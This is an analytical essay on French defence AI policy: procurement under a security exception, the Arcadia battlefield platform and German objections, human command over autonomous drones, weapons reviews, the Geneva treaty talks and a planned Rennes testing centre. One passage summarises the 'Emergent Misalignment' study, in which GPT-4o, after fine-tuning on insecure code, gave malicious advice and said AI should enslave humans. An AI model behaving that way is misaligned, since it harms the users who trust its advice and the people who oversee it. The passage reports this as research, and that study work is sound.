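On 19 June 2026, at the opening of AMIAD's new building in Bruz, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, which gave the ministry a legal tool for choosing its suppliers more freely. She said the declaration put AI on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

The ministry cited European law only in general terms. The likely basis is Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with arms, munitions and war material. Normally a public buyer must advertise a large contract and let companies from across the EU compete. Under the exception, the ministry could negotiate directly with a few suppliers it trusts. Vautrin said this could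 cut purchasing times from months to weeks when necessary and let the ministry bring in promising start-ups sooner.

The ministry reasoned that ordinary procedures struggle to deliver speed, advanced technology and trustworthy suppliers together. This is plausible for software that changes every few months. But the exception removes some of the competition that protects the state from high prices and favouritism. The EU's Court of Justice also interprets the exception strictly, and a government that relies on it must be able to show why its security required departing from normal rules.

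The ministry defined defence AI narrowly, as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. A targeting program clearly qualifies, but GenIAl, the staff chatbot, and a program that drafts contracts seem not to. If the basis is Article 346, the narrow wording makes sense, because the article concerns military goods and doesn't let governments avoid the rules for office software.

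Vautrin gave broader examples, calling the decision crucial for cybersecurity, intelligence, the conduct of operations and the preparation of forces. It isn't obvious whether the definition covers a program that sorts satellite images, which may help to choose a target one day and support a routine report the next. Asgard is another doubtful case, since it trains models for weapons but is not part of a weapon.

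AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision. The ministry said that in the following months the agency would introduce ways to speed up purchases and assert the ministry's particular interests, but did not describe them. The agency will therefore have a large say in how the ministry uses the exception, although it also builds AI and has partners among the companies that might benefit. A rule for deciding which programs qualify, published where security allows, would make the arrangement easier to trust.

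### Arcadia and the German objection

Arcadia is France's attempt to avoid becoming dependent on foreign software. Armies collect more data from satellites, radars, drones and soldiers than any commander can read, and Arcadia uses AI to combine the data into a single picture of the battlefield. It is a French alternative to the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO bought in 2025 to help commanders identify targets, follow events and plan operations.

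General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, called Arcadia "our response to Maven" and asked whether France should adopt the American system blindly. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reports that the French were developing Arcadia with Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, part of the aerospace group Safran. The army had already tried Arcadia in exercises including Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. It planned to use the system with allies in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026 at CWIX, a NATO exercise that tests whether national systems can work together.

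AMIAD's part in Arcadia is unclear and may be small. Justel credited the army, the general staff and the Commissariat au numérique de défense. Le Fil IA, a news site written by AI agents, lists Arcadia among current projects in its summary of a Numerama interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director. The summary does not describe what the agency contributes. Arcadia does build on Rondepierre's earlier Artemis IA programme. If AMIAD joins the commissariat as planned, it will also belong to the same organisation as one of Arcadia's developers.

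Justel's technical objection to Maven was that it had not integrated NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards, which are meant to let allied systems exchange information. He said Arcadia was designed to meet them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of the standards and that the company was working with NATO towards certification. A NATO spokesman said Maven did allow allies to work together. Palantir also offered to integrate Maven with Arcadia. If NATO completes the certification, France's case for Arcadia will have to rest mostly on control, since Maven is already in use and Arcadia is not.

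Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026) reports that Arcadia, which the ministry presented to the press on 29 September 2026, will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. The main contracts were still open in October. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reported that Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid for every layer of the platform, against strong competition from less prominent rivals. If one company won every layer, the ministry could come to depend on that company much as it now depends on the contractors that control the design of its ships and aircraft.

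The chief of the defence staff made the political argument the same month, saying that mastery of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not leave it to China or the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). German officials have applied much the same reasoning to France. In internal notes that Politico Europe obtained, summarised in Stanciuc's *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (2026), they worried that adopting Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They wrote that work with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". Stanciuc adds that Brussels had already refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest.

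The German objection is hard for France to dismiss because it follows from the French ministry's own definition. If sovereignty means controlling a system's design and operation, software under French control makes only France sovereign. Germany might still prefer a French supplier to an American one, but that is a judgment about which ally is more reliable. Justel said other Europeans had told him they took Maven for lack of a choice and would support a European alternative, though they may have meant one they would help control.

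France could answer part of the objection by giving partners the source code and the right to change it and run it on their own computers. French companies would then lose some of their commercial advantage. The German officials were prepared to accept a more limited arrangement in which Germany would build its own platform and make sure it could exchange information with Arcadia. That would protect German control, but Europe would pay for similar software at least twice, and Britain is already working on its own system.

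## Human command over autonomous weapons

Rondepierre also argues that officers must stay in charge of weapons that can find or attack targets by themselves. He explained his view to the defence committee in January 2025, mainly when Geneviève Darrieussecq, a centrist deputy, asked whether international rules for military AI were possible. His reasoning, in the Assemblée nationale's record, has four steps:

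1. Commanders remain responsible for what a system does.
2. They can exercise that responsibility only if they have the means to direct the system.
3. AMIAD must therefore supply those means, and Rondepierre would consider his mission a failure if it did not.
4. Existing law already covers much of the subject, so he personally doubted that more regulation was necessary.

Rondepierre wants an identifiable officer to answer for how the forces use a drone. This is broader than "command responsibility" in international criminal law, under which a court can punish commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That doctrine fits drones badly because a drone cannot commit a crime.

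Rondepierre is mostly right to link responsibility to control, but a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can direct may still deserve blame for launching it. Blame is harder to assign if the commander launched it because engineers said it was reliable. AMIAD therefore has to give commanders accurate information about a system's faults as well as ways to steer it.

### The jammed drone

Rondepierre gives the example of a drone over a battlefield where the enemy is jamming radio signals. A jammer overwhelms the signal between drone and operator with noise, so the operator may lose the video, the ability to steer, or both. Rondepierre told the deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost permanent and that French drones and other aircraft would therefore need autonomy.

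While the link to the weapon works, a commander can look at the target and approve the strike at the moment of firing. If the link is likely to fail, Rondepierre said, the commander can give the machine a clear order beforehand that sets how it should behave and when it may fire. Such an order might allow a drone to attack only tanks, within an area of three square kilometres, for the next twenty minutes.

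Under an advance order, the commander still chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, and an investigator can later read the order and judge whether it was reasonable. But the commander has approved only a description of a target, and nobody looks at the actual vehicle before the drone hits it. If a tank's crew surrenders or an ambulance stops beside it, a person watching the video could call off the strike. The drone will do so only if its engineers prepared it to recognise that situation. The laws of war require armies to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, but nobody can send the order to cancel while the link to the drone is cut.

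Armies have always used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells, but gunners fire at a place somebody chose, whereas this drone chooses among the things its sensors detect. Its results therefore depend heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose its software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and ten tractors, it will on average pick out 9.5 tanks and 0.1 tractors. Near a town with ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, the same software under the same order will on average pick out 9.5 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets will be wrong. A commander can't set sensible conditions without knowing the error rates and roughly how many civilians are nearby.

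Despite jamming, an operator can sometimes avoid giving a drone a broad advance order by picking out a particular vehicle while the link still works and letting the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. A person has then at least seen the target. Live approval also remains possible with the fibre-optic drones that Russian and Ukrainian forces fly, because radio jammers cannot affect the cable, although it limits the drones' range and can snag. The case for letting a drone search for its own targets is therefore strongest where these alternatives fail, such as at long range.

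### Whether engineers know what their systems will do

Rondepierre told the deputies it was an illusion to think that the technologies AMIAD works on escape human control. He said the engineers who produce a system know its effects "very exactly" and can explain them.

This fairly describes some parts of a weapon. Ordinary code can compare a drone's position with a boundary and block firing outside it. Engineers can read and thoroughly test that code, but it depends on position data that an enemy may falsify by interfering with satellite navigation.

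That description is much less accurate for the part that recognises a tank. Engineers don't write the rules for that part. The model learns them from examples. Engineers can measure how often the model is right on test images but can't list every image on which it will fail. The enemy will try to produce such images with paint, nets and decoys.

Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found stranger behavior in a large language model and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had given GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a set of test questions, it did things like give malicious advice or say that AI should enslave humans.

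AMIAD also adapts outside models by training them further, and the ministry uses Mistral AI's technology to steer the Pendragon robots. Betley's experiment is strong evidence that knowing a model's training data isn't enough to predict exactly how the model will behave. Its examples were deliberately bad, so it doesn't imply that AMIAD's models will fail in the same way.

Mistral, the supplier, won't make the decision for the ministry either. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026) that choices about deployment and use were not the company's business. He described getting a model to follow its users' instructions as a goal, which is more cautious than Rondepierre's wording.

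A weaker version of Rondepierre's claim would be easier to defend. Engineers can measure how a system performs in the conditions they have tested, set firm limits on the parts they can't fully predict, and tell commanders which conditions they haven't tested. That would be enough for many uses, but commanders would still be responsible for some errors that nobody could have foreseen individually.

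### The evidence in a weapons review

Rondepierre's view of legal reviews fits this weaker version better. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including France, to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. He told the deputies that he did not think AI called these reviews into question, but said it changed the kind of evidence the ministry had to provide.

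Reviewers of an artillery shell can study the blast, the fragments and how far shots land from the aiming point. Shells of the same type behave much alike, so reviewers can learn a good deal about the rest from a sample. Reviewers of a drone that recognises targets would also need to know where the training images came from, how often the software confuses civilian vehicles with military ones, and what it does when its confidence in an identification is low. Test results from open country in summer may not hold in snow or in a city.

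Retraining complicates this process. An army may want to update its recognition software every few weeks as the enemy changes its camouflage, but the old test results may not apply to the new version. The ministry has to decide which updates are large enough to need another review. Reviewing all of them would delay the software until it was out of date, but with too few reviews, commanders would be relying on test results from an earlier version.

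Rondepierre is right that the legal question remains the same. But Article 36 sets no common testing standard, and each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so two armies could follow the same law and accept very different error rates.

### The deputies' challenges

Several deputies doubted that the ministry's safeguards were sufficient. Aurélien Saintoul, from the left-wing La France insoumise, asked about AMIAD's part in negotiations on "killer robots". Rondepierre called these a caricatured example and said very dangerous activity was already taking place in cyberspace. He said AMIAD did not develop that kind of technology but had to think about how adversaries might use it. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a killer robot, since the agency's programme for the minister's visit in June 2026 included a demonstration of automated identification and firing.

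Catherine Hervieu, another deputy on the left, said that Israeli operators reportedly looked only very briefly at the targets AI suggested before ordering strikes, and asked what AMIAD thought of this. Rondepierre declined to comment on international news, so he did not say whether he considered such checks adequate.

Officers describe combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and one purpose of military AI is to shorten it. Rondepierre said that if the cycle becomes almost instantaneous, humans will no longer be able to follow it. He did not consider this inevitable, because people choose its speed when they design and deploy a system. He said AMIAD works with the armed forces so that they can always make decisions that make sense.

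Designers can limit how many targets a program suggests in an hour, or make it show the evidence for each one before an officer can approve it. But commanders also have a say, and those whose opponents fire faster will want to remove any delay. Rondepierre told the deputies that France had to prepare for adversaries who might not share its ethical concerns. Commanders may accept slow checks when planning a strike on a building but refuse them when defending a ship against missiles.

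Hervieu's example also suggests that, in the jammed-drone case, an advance order may give a human more control than approval at the moment of firing. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each of dozens of targets may exercise less judgment than one who spends an hour writing a narrow advance order.

Sébastien Saint-Pasteur, a Socialist deputy, asked whether the ministry's ethics committee was enough, given the speed of change and the range of subjects, from killer robots to augmented soldiers. Rondepierre said he wasn't sure it was for him to judge. He said the ministry had a clear doctrine and had worked out in detail what guarantees it must offer. He added that if deputies asked him about a particular system the next day, he could show them evidence of how his agency had applied the ethical rules.

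That offer is useful, and deputies could test it by asking about one of the armed robots. The committee visited AMIAD in 2024, and its opinions shape the ministry's policy, but it is a weak check on individual weapons because it only advises and cannot stop a programme.

### What France rejects and what it accepts

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones if they remain under command. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. The ethics committee distinguished the two kinds of weapon in an April 2021 opinion. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules and attack without commanders having assessed the situation. Under its definition, a partially autonomous weapon may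 identify targets and even open fire, but only within limits that commanders have set.

This policy rules out a weapon that rewrites its own mission, which no responsible officer should want. It still lets France use ship defences that may have to fire at incoming missiles before a person can react, and drones that continue their mission when jammed. France therefore doesn't have to give up all autonomy in its weapons while its opponents develop it.

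The main objection is that a ban on weapons outside all control covers almost nothing an army would buy, since armies want weapons that obey orders. The ban permits most of the difficult cases, including a drone that searches a town for several hours under an advance order. Whether that drone is "under command" depends on how narrow the order is, and the distinction alone doesn't establish how narrow it must be.

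France took the same approach abroad in 2022, when it joined six other European countries in proposing that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Banning some of these weapons and regulating the rest has wide support, but states disagree about which weapons to ban and whether the rules should be binding.

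The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years, settled neither question at their conference in Geneva in November 2026. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).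 For now, the French distinction remains a national policy that a future government could change.

### Whether a treaty would help

Rondepierre doubts regulation largely because of proliferation. He told the deputies that one motivated person could create a massive campaign of faked videos, and that such software would be difficult to control. He expected any new rules to govern uses of AI, as the EU's AI Act does for civilians. That act doesn't restrict French weapons, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. When Catherine Rimbert of the Rassemblement National worried that European rules would hold France back, he replied that weapons remained a matter for each state, though he said this needed checking.

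His point about proliferation is a good argument against trying to ban software that anyone can copy, but a weaker one against the treaty many campaigners want, which would also govern how weapons are used. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has since 2021 proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on where and for how long they operate, as well as human supervision with the ability to intervene in time.

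Rondepierre's advance orders could contain similar limits on targets, area and time. He would leave those limits to commanders working under existing law, whereas a treaty would set a minimum that no commander could drop under pressure. The Red Cross's demand for timely intervention would also be hard to meet with a drone that has lost its link, so a treaty that included this demand might forbid the drone in his example or confine it to very short flights.

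Supporters of a treaty think delay is dangerous because armies are already using the technology. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, as saying it puts civilians and humanity at risk. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). States set a precedent in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons under the same convention, before armies had come to depend on them.

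Sceptics can answer that autonomy is much harder to verify than a laser. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. Darrieussecq herself thought international regulation somewhat illusory because states currently respect so few rules, and Russia's conduct in Geneva supports her view. But a treaty without Russia could still bind France and its allies to common limits, and it would give French courts and deputies a firmer standard than ministry policy for holding commanders to account. Rondepierre's argument that existing law is enough would be more convincing if that law specified how reliable a weapon must be.

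### The international centre in Rennes

Allies can work on common tests without waiting for a treaty, and this work is a main task of the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), planned for Rennes. Its staff will also study the conditions for deploying AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique. An ally that receives a target suggestion from French software needs to know how often such suggestions are wrong, and a common test would let it compare the French error rate with that of its own software. The results could also provide some of the evidence that Rondepierre thinks weapons reviews now need, although each state would still decide how many errors to accept.

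*France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that France can't rival the United States or China in technological scale but can shape standards for military AI. The Rennes centre gives France a practical way to try, though its start has been modest. In a challenge held in the city from 12 to 14 November, eight teams, three of them foreign, worked on using military maps to improve logistics.

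The centre will be separate from AMIAD but close to it. The ministry chose one of AMIAD's deputy directors, Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, to present the centre to the press, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026). Rondepierre said France wanted to work with its allies to master and adopt AI more quickly in support of military operations. Good testing will sometimes slow adoption, because some systems will fail. French staff will fill half of the 34 posts in the minimum plan, so the partners will need enough authority to report bad results about AMIAD's own software.

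In October, before France announced that it would go ahead without NATO's accreditation, La Lettre reported that the United States had initially resisted the project and that its opening depended on NATO agreeing by Christmas. The ministry then invited representatives of 22 countries to a founding conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced there that they intended to join, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). Britain was not among the four, although La Lettre had named it as one of the project's backers a month earlier. Germany's decision is understandable despite its officials' objections to Arcadia, since sharing test methods doesn't require Germany to run its forces on French software.

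The participating countries still have to draft the centre's founding texts, and they plan to formalise their commitments at a meeting in March 2027. France wants the centre to be fully operational that year. The centre's funding was still unsettled a week before the conference, so the governments will probably have to agree on who pays as well as who controls the tests.
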